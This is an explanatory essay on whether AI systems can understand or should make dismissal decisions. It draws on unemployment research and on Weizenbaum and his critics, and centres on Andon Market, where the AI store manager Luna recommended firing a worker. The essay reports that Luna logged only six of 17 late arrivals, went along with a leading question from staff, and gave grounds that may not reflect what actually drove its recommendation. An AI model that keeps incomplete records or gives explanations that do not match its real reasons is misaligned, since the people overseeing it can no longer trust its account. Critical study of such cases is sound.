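# Can an AI system understand what taking away a person's livelihood means? Calculation, judgment and when a system should refuse or defer

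## What is decided when someone loses a livelihood?

Employers, gig-work platforms and welfare agencies use software in decisions that can end a person's income. Some of it recommends dismissals, some closes the accounts through which drivers and couriers get jobs, and some flags people for loss of benefits. Software is called an automated decision system when its score, classification or recommendation replaces or assists a human decision about a person. Many such systems apply rules that a programmer wrote or a formula that a statistician fitted to past cases. Newer ones may contain a language model (a system trained on text to predict and produce text, such as Claude or GPT). A few are AI agents, which are language models that have tools, memory and a goal and can take actions over time, such as drawing up a rota, emailing the staff or proposing a dismissal.

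These systems help to take away livelihoods. A livelihood is the work or entitlement a person depends on for income, together with the standing and daily structure that come with it. People disagree about whether a machine can understand such a loss, and whether it needs to. Working through one small case makes it easier to see where they disagree.

### Five steps in a dismissal for lateness

A warehouse worker's shift starts at six. On three mornings in one month, the time clock records her arrival at 6:11, 6:09 and 6:20. Under the company handbook, three late arrivals in a month are grounds for discipline, and her manager dismisses her. The dismissal involves five steps, though it looks like a single act, and a manager in a hurry may skip some of them.

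1. Establishing the facts. The manager finds out when she arrived, whether the clock was right, and whether anyone changed her shift the night before.
2. Applying a rule. Three arrivals after six in one month meet the handbook's condition.
3. Weighing circumstances. The bus company cut its early service that month. She has nine years without a complaint. Two colleagues also come in late and nobody minds. On the other side, the packing line stood idle twice because of her.
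4. Choosing among responses. The manager could give a warning, move her start to 6:30, or dismiss her.
5. Answering for the choice. The manager tells her, gives reasons, hears her reply, and takes the consequences if the decision was wrong.

Applying the rule is calculation, which means performing fixed or learned operations on represented data to produce an output. Here the operations are subtraction and counting, which software does more reliably than a tired manager.

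Establishing the facts is only partly calculation. The employer presumably wants to know whether the worker is reliable, and clock-in times are a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that. A worker who waits at a locked gate until 6:09 leaves the same record as one who overslept. Someone has to suspect that the record is incomplete before anyone will ask why the worker clocked in late.

Weighing the circumstances and choosing a response call for judgment, which means deciding what matters in a particular case and what to do about it when no rule settles the answer, and being answerable for that decision. Nine good years and an idle packing line have no common unit. A firm can create one by awarding points for tenure and deducting points for stoppages, and a machine-learning system can infer the points from what past managers did. The weighing then becomes calculation, but it still depends on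 the judgment of people who never met her. Either somebody decided earlier, or a run of past managers decided without quite noticing, that tenure deserves so many points and a cancelled bus deserves none. The available responses matter too. If a system can output only "no action", "warning" and "terminate", it cannot propose a 6:30 start.

Answering for the choice is the hardest of the five to describe as calculation, because it is not a way of reaching an output. Software can print a list of reasons, but if the dismissal was wrong, the employer owes her something and the manager has to face her.

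The two definitions distinguish calculation from judgment by whether the decision-maker has a settled rule to follow and whether someone is accountable for the result. A sceptic may argue that judgment is just calculation nobody has written down yet, and the definitions leave that question open.

The same five steps apply to a decision to stop a benefit or close a driver's account. Automation can merge them, so that an account closes when a score crosses a threshold, without anyone weighing whether it should.

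### What people lose

The more a person stands to lose, the more care the decision deserves. The classic evidence on such losses comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that grew up around a textile factory. The factory shut down in stages between July 1929 and February 1930, and when a research team from Vienna arrived in the winter of 1931, about three-quarters of the families were living on unemployment relief. *Marienthal* (1933), by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, combines official records with what the team learned by giving out clothing, running courses and holding a free clinic. The team also took down 62 life histories and had 80 people fill in an hour-by-hour record of one day.

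They estimated that 23% of families were "unbroken", still making plans and looking for work. Another 70% were "resigned"; they kept the household in order and the children clean but had no hopes or plans. The remaining 7% had collapsed into despair or apathy. The extra free time did not make up for the loss. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. On the time sheets, 52% gave their occupation as "unemployed". Many of the women, including a 29-year-old who said "It's not only for the money", wanted the factory back even though a shift there had meant housework late into the night.

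In Marienthal, 88 of 100 men wore no watch, and wives complained that husbands who used to be punctual now came late to lunch. Jahoda and colleagues concluded that "punctuality loses meaning" when nothing definitely has to happen at any hour. This bears directly on the warehouse case, because an employer may read punctuality as a trait of the worker, while in Marienthal it came at least partly from having a job.

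The relief payments were a livelihood too, and officials could withdraw them. Villagers sent the authorities anonymous letters accusing neighbours of casual work while on relief, an offence for which people often lost their payments for a long time. Of the 28 accusations that arrived in 1930–31, 21 were unfounded. If officials had acted on them all without checking the facts, most of the people they penalised would have been innocent.

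The study cannot cleanly separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty. Average monthly income per head, adjusted for household make-up, ran from 34 schillings among the unbroken families down to 19 among the apathetic ones. Sixty people, mostly young and probably among the most energetic, had already emigrated. The whole village had also lost its work at once. The study warned that where only some people lose their jobs, despair might set in at a higher income, since people compare themselves with those around them. A woman who loses her job for lateness is in that position, because her neighbours still have theirs.

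Jahoda's later work distinguished the manifest benefit of a job, its pay, from latent ones such as time structure, status and social inclusion. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) applies the distinction to welfare policy. It argues that an unconditional basic income supplies cash, safety and autonomy but does not by itself supply the latent benefits, which matters more for some recipients than for others. Experimental evidence from Marienthal itself supports the distinction. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2022) evaluated a programme that offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident. Participants who had not yet started already reported better wellbeing, status and social inclusion than comparable people in other towns who were not eligible. They had not yet been paid, though looking forward to a wage may explain some of the difference.

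The starkest numbers concern death. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers to federal death records running to 2006. They took men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, and counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 while the firm was shrinking to at least 30% below its peak employment. For each man and year they modelled the probability p that a man alive at the start of the year would die during it:

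ln(p / (1 − p)) = δD + βx + terms for age and calendar year

Here D is 1 if the man has already lost his job in such a layoff and 0 otherwise, and x contains his earlier earnings and similar controls. Because p is small, δ is roughly the proportional rise in the death rate. The rise averaged about 17% over the whole period, but it was much larger at first. The death rate was 50–100% higher than expected in the year after the layoff, and still 10–15% higher twenty years later. If this increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men close to retirement showed little effect.

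Mass layoffs suit this kind of study because a firm's collapse has little to do with any one man's health. When someone is dismissed for lateness, illness may have caused the lateness, and in a raw comparison, deaths from that illness would look like effects of the dismissal. The Pennsylvania figures therefore do not measure what happens to people whom an employer singles out. They also come from long-serving men in a severe recession, in a country where losing a job can mean losing health insurance. Sullivan and von Wachter did find higher mortality among men who left firms that were not shrinking, but that group includes men who resigned as well as men who were dismissed.

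They also estimated that the long-run fall in average earnings could account for 50–75% of the lasting effect on mortality. The estimate rests on a correlation between earnings and mortality, so it is suggestive at best. Still, much of the harm may come simply from lost money, which counts against the view that work matters mainly for its meaning.

Later work mostly points the same way, with smaller effects in some places.

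| Study | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, Kezios and colleagues (2025), in *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022* | 7,234 US adults, men and women | Death rate 1.23 times as high after one layoff (95% interval 1.00 to 1.51); 1.30 times after two or more (0.96 to 1.77) |
| Song and Lim (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality* | 3,494 workers at Chinese state firms | Death rate 1.50 times as high after job loss |
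| *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* | Older Dutch men with steady careers | Chance of dying within five years up by 0.60 percentage points after a firm closure |

The American confidence intervals touch or cross 1, so chance alone could nearly explain the results. European results have long been mixed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite excess deaths after plant closures in Sweden but none in Finland. Mortality probably rises after job loss, but the size of the increase seems to depend on the country and on who loses the job.

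There is far more data on mental health. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, pooled 237 studies that compared people at one moment and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people's mental health was worse by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51), and 34% of them had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. The gap was wider for men, for blue-collar workers and in countries with weak unemployment protection. The studies over time and the natural experiments persuaded Paul and Moser that unemployment itself causes distress. They also found that distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs, which could produce a gap even if unemployment did no harm, but this effect was weak.

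A newer review, *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* (Sterud, Lunde and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. It used only studies that followed people over time, 38 in all, and found a difference of 0.19 standard deviations, with symptoms easing once people found work again. Sterud and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low. The two reviews cover different outcomes, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but 0.19 is the safer guide to how losing a job affects an average person. The quality of the job may matter too. *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health*, a Danish cohort study, found no significant difference in psychiatric treatment rates between unemployed people and workers on fixed-term contracts. This null result proves little on its own, but it fits the suspicion that an insecure job protects people less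 than a steady one.

A dismissal also affects how the worker sees herself, which none of these measures captures. *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment* (Cordasco and Véliz, 2025) defines self-esteem as the ability to take pride in one's attainments or advantages, and describes four ways people draw it from work. They may provide for themselves and their families, like the janitor in one of the paper's examples, who need not enjoy the job to be proud of what it pays for. They may also win recognition from others, do something they are particularly suited to, or serve some good beyond the job, as a doctor does. The warehouse worker immediately loses the pride of providing, and probably some recognition too. She keeps her skill, though nobody asks her to use it.

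Cordasco and Véliz treat self-respect separately, describing it as wanting others to fully acknowledge one's rights and resenting being used or degraded. They write about workers replaced by technology and argue from examples, so applying this to dismissals is an inference, though it seems a fair one. Closing a factory is not a judgment on anyone who worked there, but dismissing someone for lateness is. A woman who admits she was late can still resent that nobody asked about the bus.

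### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about software and dismissals move between three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Can a machine understand what the worker loses? Can it decide well, dismissing only people whom a careful and informed employer would dismiss? Should it decide, even if it can do so well?

A supervisor who once lost a job may understand exactly what dismissal does to a person and still sack the wrong worker out of dislike. A computer that applies a threshold to clock-in times doesn't understand this, but in a warehouse with good records and a sensible threshold, it might pick out the same people as a careful manager. A worker dismissed this way might accept that the result was correct and still object that no person heard her out.

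A language model can recite the mortality figures from Pennsylvania on request, but whether that counts towards understanding them depends on what one takes understanding to be. All three questions arise in the case of Luna, an AI store manager that recommended firing a worker.

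## What happened when an AI store manager recommended firing a worker?

Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, games and branded merchandise, opened on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see how they fail, signed a three-year lease and told an agent called Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and had $100,000, a company card, a phone, email, internet access and the shop's security cameras. It picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, some after a single short phone call. When people say that Luna "decided" or "recommended" something, they mean at least that the model produced text to that effect, though it is harder to say whether anything more went on.

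On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee. As far as the company knew, no AI boss had done so before. TIME reported the case the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026).

The staff's legal employer has always been Andon Labs, not Luna. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company employs them with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, it does so to ensure that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Luna had also discussed firing in *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post it produced 13 days after the store opened. Asked by someone online whether it could fire people, Luna answered that it technically could but would work with the person first, adding, "If someone's livelihood is at stake, that's serious."

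### From the handbook to the dismissal

Luna had written an employee handbook before it hired anyone. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* sets out the attendance policy, which was similar to the warehouse rule described earlier. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and lateness after a warning could lead to shorter hours or dismissal.

One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. On a Sunday when nobody else was working, this meant the shop opened 68 minutes late. Another time the employee wrote ahead to say they would arrive at 10:45. Luna replied "no problem at all", told them not to rush, and said the shop was always quiet at that hour. They clocked in at 11:08. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Luna logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. Andon Labs had already noticed this leniency more widely. Luna and Mona, an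 agent that runs a café for the company in Stockholm, had together approved all 26 requests for time off and given no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals.

Part of the explanation is that a language model works only from the text it is given at each step, so an agent that runs for months has to keep everything else in stored files and fetch it when needed. The handbook was no longer in the text Luna was working from, so it had no effect on the replies. Luna had updated the handbook earlier, after the security camera showed an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour, according to the business magazine SUCCESS.

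An Andon Labs staff member eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a "documented verbal warning", which was milder than the written warning its own policy allowed. It ruled out dismissal for now because there was "no prior formal step on file", and offered to go further if the staff thought it was giving something too little weight.

The staff member answered that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place offline. According to TechFeed, they included a written warning. Profile.ru's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian retelling of the TIME report, gives the next message from the log. In it, the staff member mentioned the constant lateness, said something seemed to go wrong on every shift, and asked Luna to consider whether this was really the right place for the employee. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, later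 admitted that this was a leading question.

Luna reviewed the record and recommended firing the employee. Besides the lateness, it cited breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. The spending complaint seems to stem from a snack run on the company card. Luna first approved the run and then tried to stop it, but the employee went anyway. Luna also gave the option of a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan instead of dismissal.

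People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised telling the worker in a conversation, so a person had to do it, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

One incident prominent in the coverage probably played no part in the decision. The employee messaged during a solo shift that they were leaving, and Luna replied "STOP, please do not leave." *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) presents this as part of the lead-up to the firing. But Luna wrote in its note on the incident, which Mint quotes, that it "reinforces the separation already greenlit". The staff had already approved the dismissal when Luna added the incident to the file.

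The human review was also narrow. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Andon Labs told TIME its people step in only when Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. Under that standard, a reviewer could let a legal and ethical dismissal stand without considering whether the two-week plan would have been better.

### Two conflicts between the reports

News reports that Luna warned the employee appear to conflict with the log. The Next Web writes that Luna issued "progressive warnings" and arranged extra training over several months, and Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* also says Luna gave repeated warnings. But according to the log, Luna had no formal step on file when it made its first proposal. Most likely, Andon Labs staff gave the warnings in person and some reporters credited them to Luna. If so, the employee was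 getting formal warnings from staff while Luna was saying "no problem at all", and Luna had only a staff member's word for the fact that made dismissal possible.

The reports also name two different models. The Next Web and AI Directory, whose description of the shop predates the dismissal, both say Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs' announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, says that Luna "was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time". Both can be true if the company switched models between April and August, and the company's own statement is the better source for the dismissal. Some of the lenient replies may therefore have come from a different model than the recommendation to dismiss, so it is risky to read the whole story as one manager gradually losing patience.

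### The same case on other models

Andon Labs replayed the scenario on seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal in every run. The more capable models did so more consistently, except for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which never did. After a user on X guessed that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would have kept the employee, the company tested that model too, and it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

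The company's announcement says that "most models would have done the same", and four out of seven is a majority. But three runs are very few. A model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time has about a one in three chance of doing so in all three runs (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so a model that did it "every time" may still be quite inconsistent. The replays also show only how models respond to this file and, presumably, this staff member's messages, not what any of them would have done with the file alone.

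The hiring tests are more revealing because in those Andon Labs changed the information it gave the models. Luna had found a candidate to replace the dismissed employee. The candidate had missed the first interview and had changed jobs often, which Luna interpreted as broad experience. Across the models, all 21 replays recommended hiring. When Andon Labs added a reminder of what the dismissed employee had done, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first.

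The reminder concerned somebody else, but it drew attention to a risk that had been visible in the candidate's application all along. Luna became only slightly more cautious. It failed to reach any of the referees, but still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, and 17 of the 21 replays ended in the same recommendation. The candidate missed out only because Andon Labs required one confirmed reference and none came.

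In the handbook episode, too, Luna had access to the relevant information, but it affected the output only after a person pointed to it. This is a serious weakness in a manager, because judging a case well depends largely on noticing what is relevant without being told.

### Was Luna lenient, or led?

Petersson denied that the experiment showed an AI boss to be more ruthless than a human one. "We saw that a human boss would probably fire them much sooner," he told reporters. He also said that because a person would have acted earlier, the company did not consider the dismissal unethical. That defence is weak because plenty of human bosses fire people quickly and badly, and being slower than they are does not make a dismissal fair.

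The comparison is plausible, although nobody gave the same file to a human manager to test it. Felix, an employee who spoke to TIME, agreed that a human boss would probably have dismissed his colleague earlier. But he found working under an AI "nauseating and disgusting", said he was there because he needed a job, and hoped AI managers would not spread. An unnamed employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity". He thought the dismissed colleague was unreliable and strange to work with, and worried more about Luna's failure to make money. The two views are compatible, and the shop is so small that both interviews may be with the same man.

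Critics focus on how people influenced the decision. Barmann writes that Luna seems to have been "led to this decision by the humans" and calls the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs. In *AI-Informed Dismissal*, Corbeels (2026) argues that people both shaped the decision and carried it out, which leaves it unclear who is accountable. The newsletter LobsterBlog goes furthest, writing that "the leash was human, not algorithmic" and that Luna complied once the staff member had made the desired answer plain.

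The log supports the critics up to a point. Luna had said that a missing formal step stood in the way of dismissal, and the staff member then supplied one. A careful human manager might also have changed their mind on learning that earlier warnings had failed, so the change alone doesn't prove that Luna was merely complying. But the leading question came with the new fact, and nobody can tell from the log which of them prompted the change. Replaying the exchange with the fact but without the question would help. GPT-4o's result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the critics' account, because that model had a reputation for agreeing too readily with its users, yet it seldom acted on the hint.

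Petersson told the magazine Inc. that developers are training later models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that if such models can also fire people, the result may be a future nobody wants to live in. Luna's goal was profit, but the shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. Andon Labs attributes this partly to soft management, so a developer trying to fix it would probably start by making the model less lenient.

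The case's entry in an incident database run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, also focuses on money. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) classes the case as an AI incident because of the financial harm to the store, rather than the worker's loss of a job. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and says it does not represent its official views.

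### Who did which step

The five steps of a dismissal show how the work divided.

| Step | Luna | People at Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing the facts | Logged six of 17 late arrivals; went over the full record when asked | Supplied the earlier formal conversations |
| Applying a rule | Wrote the rule; at first proposed less than it allowed | Told Luna to look for it |
| Weighing circumstances | Listed the employee's failings | Asked whether the employee was in the right place |
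| Choosing among responses | Recommended dismissal, with a final warning and improvement plan as the alternative | Approved the dismissal |
| Answering for the choice | Advised that a person deliver the news | Carried out the dismissal as the legal employer |

Luna contributed something to the first four rows, and it had a wider range of responses than the three fixed outputs imagined for the warehouse. The last row belongs almost entirely to people. In the April blog post Luna claimed to "own the outcomes" of the shop, but a wrongly dismissed employee would have a claim against Andon Labs, not Luna.

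The biggest gap is in the first row. In the exchanges that Mint quotes, Luna never asks why the employee was late. The policy counted only *unexcused* late arrivals, so Luna couldn't apply it properly without knowing the reason. Luna's replies made it even less clear whether the arrivals counted, because an employee who gives notice and is told it is no problem could fairly claim to have been excused. The employee may have had a bad reason, or none. TIME asked the dismissed employee for comment and got no reply, so the public record is mostly the employer's account.

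The logs offer little evidence for or against understanding. The April remark about livelihoods shows that the model can produce the right sentence when someone raises the subject. By August a livelihood was actually at stake, but every ground for dismissal in TechFeed's account concerns the employee's conduct towards the shop. The kindly replies also prove little, since concern for the employee, a trained habit of agreeableness and a missing handbook would each have produced much the same messages. Luna's stated grounds may not explain its recommendation either. A stated reason is a faithful explanation only if it helped produce the output, and the staff member's question may have influenced the recommendation as much as anything on Luna's list.

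Someone who understands how much a job matters to the person who holds it has a strong reason to find out what is going wrong before recommending that the person be fired. Luna could have asked about the lateness by phone or email on 17 occasions. Asking would not have settled whether Luna understood what the job meant to the worker, since a programmer can make any system ask a question.

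## Why have some thinkers said computers should not make such decisions?

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly asked questions. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how the program scanned each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and used a fixed rule to turn the sentence into a reply. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because someone who complains about everybody usually has a particular person in mind, and the program could ask who it was.

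Weizenbaum explained all this openly, but people confided in the program anyway. D'Amato (1977) recounts in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* that Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Some clinicians thought such programs could eventually treat patients, and three of them predicted that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum, whose family had fled Nazi Germany when he was 13, found this close to monstrous. He published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976, partly in response.

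### What Weizenbaum claimed

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) reminded a critic that he saw no upper bound on the intelligence of computers. He was asking which tasks people should hand over to them.

Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council. Deciding is computation, which somebody can eventually program, while choosing comes from judgment, which involves emotions and other non-mathematical factors. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum declines to call a computer's output a judgment, because logic alone produces it and it "could have only one outcome".

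The remark about one outcome no longer describes computers well. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and GPT-4o recommended dismissing the Andon Market employee in only a fifth of its runs. But an answer can vary without being chosen, and Weizenbaum himself joked that computers could flip coins in more sophisticated ways than any human being.

His two main examples are judges and psychiatrists. He writes that computers can produce rulings and diagnoses, and may get some of them right, but that people ought not to give them the job. He gives two reasons. First, nobody now knows how to make computers wise, so nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. This objection would no longer apply if somebody found out how. Second, computers reach even correct decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", an objection that would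 remain however accurate they became.

### The argument from experience

With dismissal added to Weizenbaum's own examples, his argument about what a machine cannot know runs like this:

1. Judging some human affairs well takes an understanding that people get from living a human life.
2. A computer does not live such a life and gets its knowledge by another route.
3. So a computer lacks an understanding that it needs to judge those affairs well.
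4. Trials, psychotherapy and dismissals are among those affairs.
5. So people should not let computers decide them.

Weizenbaum's examples of such understanding include knowing what it is like to have a hand and feel what it touches. He also thought it hard to see what it could mean for a computer to hope.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed Joseph Weizenbaum's book under the title *An Unreasonable Book*. After Weizenbaum replied to a draft of the review, McCarthy (1976) responded in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He offered people who are both deaf and blind as a counterexample, because their experience differs enormously from other people's, yet they develop "surprisingly similar" views of the world. This counts against the view that understanding depends on the usual senses. But deaf and blind people still get hungry, need money or someone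 who has it, and will die, so the example doesn't test whether understanding depends on living a human life.

The philosopher James Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused lacking information with lacking competence. Moor (1979) points out in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* that a visiting doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and that a computer doesn't need to catch a bacterial infection to be good at choosing the drug. This argument works for infections because bacteria behave the same way whatever the doctor has lived through, but in a dismissal, part of the missing information is what the loss will mean to this particular worker.

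Outsiders do learn such things, though. The Marienthal researchers came from Vienna and still found out what the factory's closure had done to the villagers. A manager who has never been out of work presumably relies on what other people have told him. If he can learn from testimony, a defender of premise 1 has to explain why a machine can't. John Searle and Brian Cantwell Smith later tried to do so with their accounts of what programs lack.

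The last step of the argument from experience is the weakest. Weizenbaum grants that a computer may reach correct decisions without having lived a human life. The argument therefore gives people a reason to distrust the machine, but a long enough record of good decisions could outweigh it.

### The argument from acceptable grounds

Weizenbaum's other argument is supposed to hold however well the machine performs:

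1. A serious decision about someone must rest on grounds that people could accept, and must treat her as a whole person.
2. A computer's grounds are alien even when its answer is right, and people who submit to it come to see themselves as objects.
3. Better performance changes neither of these facts.
4. So people should not let computers make such decisions, even correctly.

In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum focuses mainly on how people come to see themselves. Lobotomy "cures" certain mental disorders, he writes, but it harms both the patient and the surgeon. While operating, surgeons have to treat the patient as an object to cut, and many end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that therapy by computer would teach patients to see people that way too.

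McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. On this view, damage to someone's sense of herself is a side effect that a proper test would count. He proposed a debate on whether machine therapy would be immoral if its makers tested it with medicine's usual precautions. His argument greatly weakens an objection to machine therapy that is meant to hold "however well it performs". Weizenbaum partly accepts the argument, since he says he cannot see how such a system could "cure" anyone in a full enough sense of the word.

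So the claim about self-image becomes a prediction of harm, and there is little evidence for it. DOCTOR's users seem to have felt listened to. The staff interviews at Andon Market were mixed, and the dismissed employee, whose reaction would matter most, has not spoken publicly.

Moor answered the remaining claim, about grounds, by asking what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". If he meant a computer's internal workings, people already accept one another's decisions without knowing how brains produce them. If he meant the reasons a computer could give, he never showed that they must always be bad. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. It had more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and could explain how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted 75% of its recommendations.

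MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the rules it displayed had produced the advice. A language model's explanations may not be, because it generates them the same way it generates its recommendations, by predicting text. Luna's list of grounds may have had little to do with its advice to dismiss. Weizenbaum's worry therefore fits some current systems better than it fitted the ones Moor was defending. But whether the worry applies now depends on the system's design, so "always and necessarily" is too strong.

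Another objection concerns responsibility. *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 complaint that no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which leaves nobody to argue with. Moor agreed that nobody can sue a computer, but he concluded that people who delegate a decision have a continuing duty to check it, while Weizenbaum concluded that they shouldn't delegate it. Respect for the worker might require more than checking, but that would have to be argued separately.

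### A computer on the bench

Anthony D'Amato, a law professor, took Weizenbaum's example of the judge and worked out what replacing one would involve. He asked readers to suppose that legal theorists had made the law completely determinate, so that every case had an answer. People would still establish the facts. Researchers would then code the relevant facts of past cases, perhaps fifty in each, record who won, and have a computer fit a regression. In its simplest form that is

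s = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is 1 if a fact is present and 0 if it is absent. The weights w are the numbers that best reproduce past results, which are scored +1 if the plaintiff won and −1 if the defendant won. A new case with a score near 1 strongly favours the plaintiff. A score near 0 means the precedents are divided, and D'Amato suggested that a higher court could re-examine every case scoring between −0.05 and 0.05.

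Suppose a firm built the same kind of system for dismissals, with +1 for "dismiss". The warehouse worker's late arrivals and the idle packing line push her score to, say, 0.6. The cancelled bus doesn't change the score, because no earlier file mentioned one and so no f stands for it. Her score falls far outside the band for review, so nobody reviews her case. Scores near zero identify cases where the recorded facts conflict, but facts that nobody thought to record don't affect the score.

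D'Amato pointed out that a computer would make litigation cheaper and results predictable, and would not favour litigants with deferential manners, as a judge might without noticing. He also thought it would be biased only if somebody programmed the bias in, which is too optimistic. If past judges favoured deferential people, and those people tended to share some recorded characteristic, the regression would put weight on that characteristic.

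He also proposed starting cautiously, with procedural questions such as which state's law applies, where he thought most people would prefer a cheap, prompt answer to a right one. He excluded criminal trials, partly because juries sometimes acquit people who are guilty under the law, and a computer bound to follow the law could not do that. Workplaces have a similar informal safeguard when a manager knows the handbook allows discipline for a third late arrival but lets it go.

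D'Amato objected to Weizenbaum mainly because of cost. Most people could not afford a therapist, so banning computer therapy would leave them with nothing. D'Amato also argued that many might gladly pay a few dollars for a session, which would be a sign that it helped them. Neither argument applies to dismissal, because workers don't ask to lose their jobs the way patients seek out therapy. The argument about cost applies somewhat to welfare, where a slow office leaves people without money, but it supports automating approvals of benefits far more than withdrawals.

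### Beginning something new, and staying in practice

Weizenbaum borrowed part of his case from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, quoting her remark that policy-makers "did not judge; they calculated". In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt argues that people, by speaking and acting among equals, can begin things that nobody could have predicted from the past. This suggests an objection to automated dismissal. A system that projects forward from past files could miss a new solution that two people might reach by talking. For example, a worker might mention her bus schedule, the manager might say the line doesn't really need her until half past six, and they could agree on a later start that no handbook provides for.

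D'Amato's computer has this fault. D'Amato himself saw it as a drawback that precedent would freeze, since new decisions would only reflect old ones, and he relied on the legislature to change the law. A firm can likewise rewrite its handbook, but that helps only later workers, not the one whose case has already been decided.

The objection is harder to make against language models, which can combine old material into options that nobody listed for them. Luna, for example, offered a two-week improvement plan. An Arendtian could reply that a new option on a list isn't the same as an agreement between people who can hold each other to it. But a manager and a warehouse worker aren't equals either, because the manager can end the worker's income. A manager who signs a dismissal without hearing the worker begins nothing new. The Arendtian argument is a case for giving the worker a say, which putting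 a human in charge doesn't guarantee.

Aristotle's ethics suggests a worry that managers who leave dismissals to software will lose the ability to judge them. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building. Practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for, also needs experience of particular cases. Managers who no longer make these decisions lose that experience, and eventually nobody in the firm can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. The worry applies even if the software currently judges better than the managers do.

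This argument supports something short of a ban, though. A firm could keep its managers in practice by giving them some cases without a recommendation. People also learn little from practice if they never find out how well they did. A manager who dismisses someone for lateness seldom learns how the employee would have done with a later start, so twenty years of dismissals may make him more confident without improving his judgment.

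### What would count as competence at dismissal?

The same gap in knowledge is also a problem for Moor, who wanted proof that a computer was competent before anyone delegated a decision to it. To show why proof was needed, he described a company that announces a computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when the computer has only listed the 20% with the least seniority.

He looked mainly to performance, meaning the record of past decisions and the reasons offered for them. He thought inspecting the program could also help, but wasn't essential if the performance was good enough. Betting on horses has a clear standard, so a bettor can be judged on a record of winners alone. Reasons matter more in grading essays, where the standard is fuzzy and nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades.

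Dismissing someone for lateness relies on both a record and a forecast. The record shows whether a worker clocked in after six on three mornings. The forecast that she will be late again next month is also right or wrong, but the employer can check it only if she still works there. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 workers for a year without showing the results to their managers, and flags 50 for dismissal. The managers dismiss 20 of the 50 and keep 30, and 18 of those 30 are punctual from then on. The system was wrong about those 18, but nobody knows how many of the 20 who left would have been punctual too, so it made between 18 and 38 mistakes in 50, or 36% to 76%. The managers probably kept the people whose explanations they believed, so the firm can't safely assume that the error rate was the same for those who left. Trying a later start or a final warning before dismissing anyone would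 be a good idea anyway, and it could also narrow the range.

Even a perfect forecast of lateness would not settle whether lateness justifies dismissal. The standard for that is imprecise, so the decision has to depend on the reasons for it. A decent justification would explain why the employee was late, what the firm had already tried, and why a milder response would not be enough. Luna's grounds for dismissal did not explain the lateness. The replays on seven models don't make up for this, because they tested whether the models agreed with one another, not whether any of them was right.

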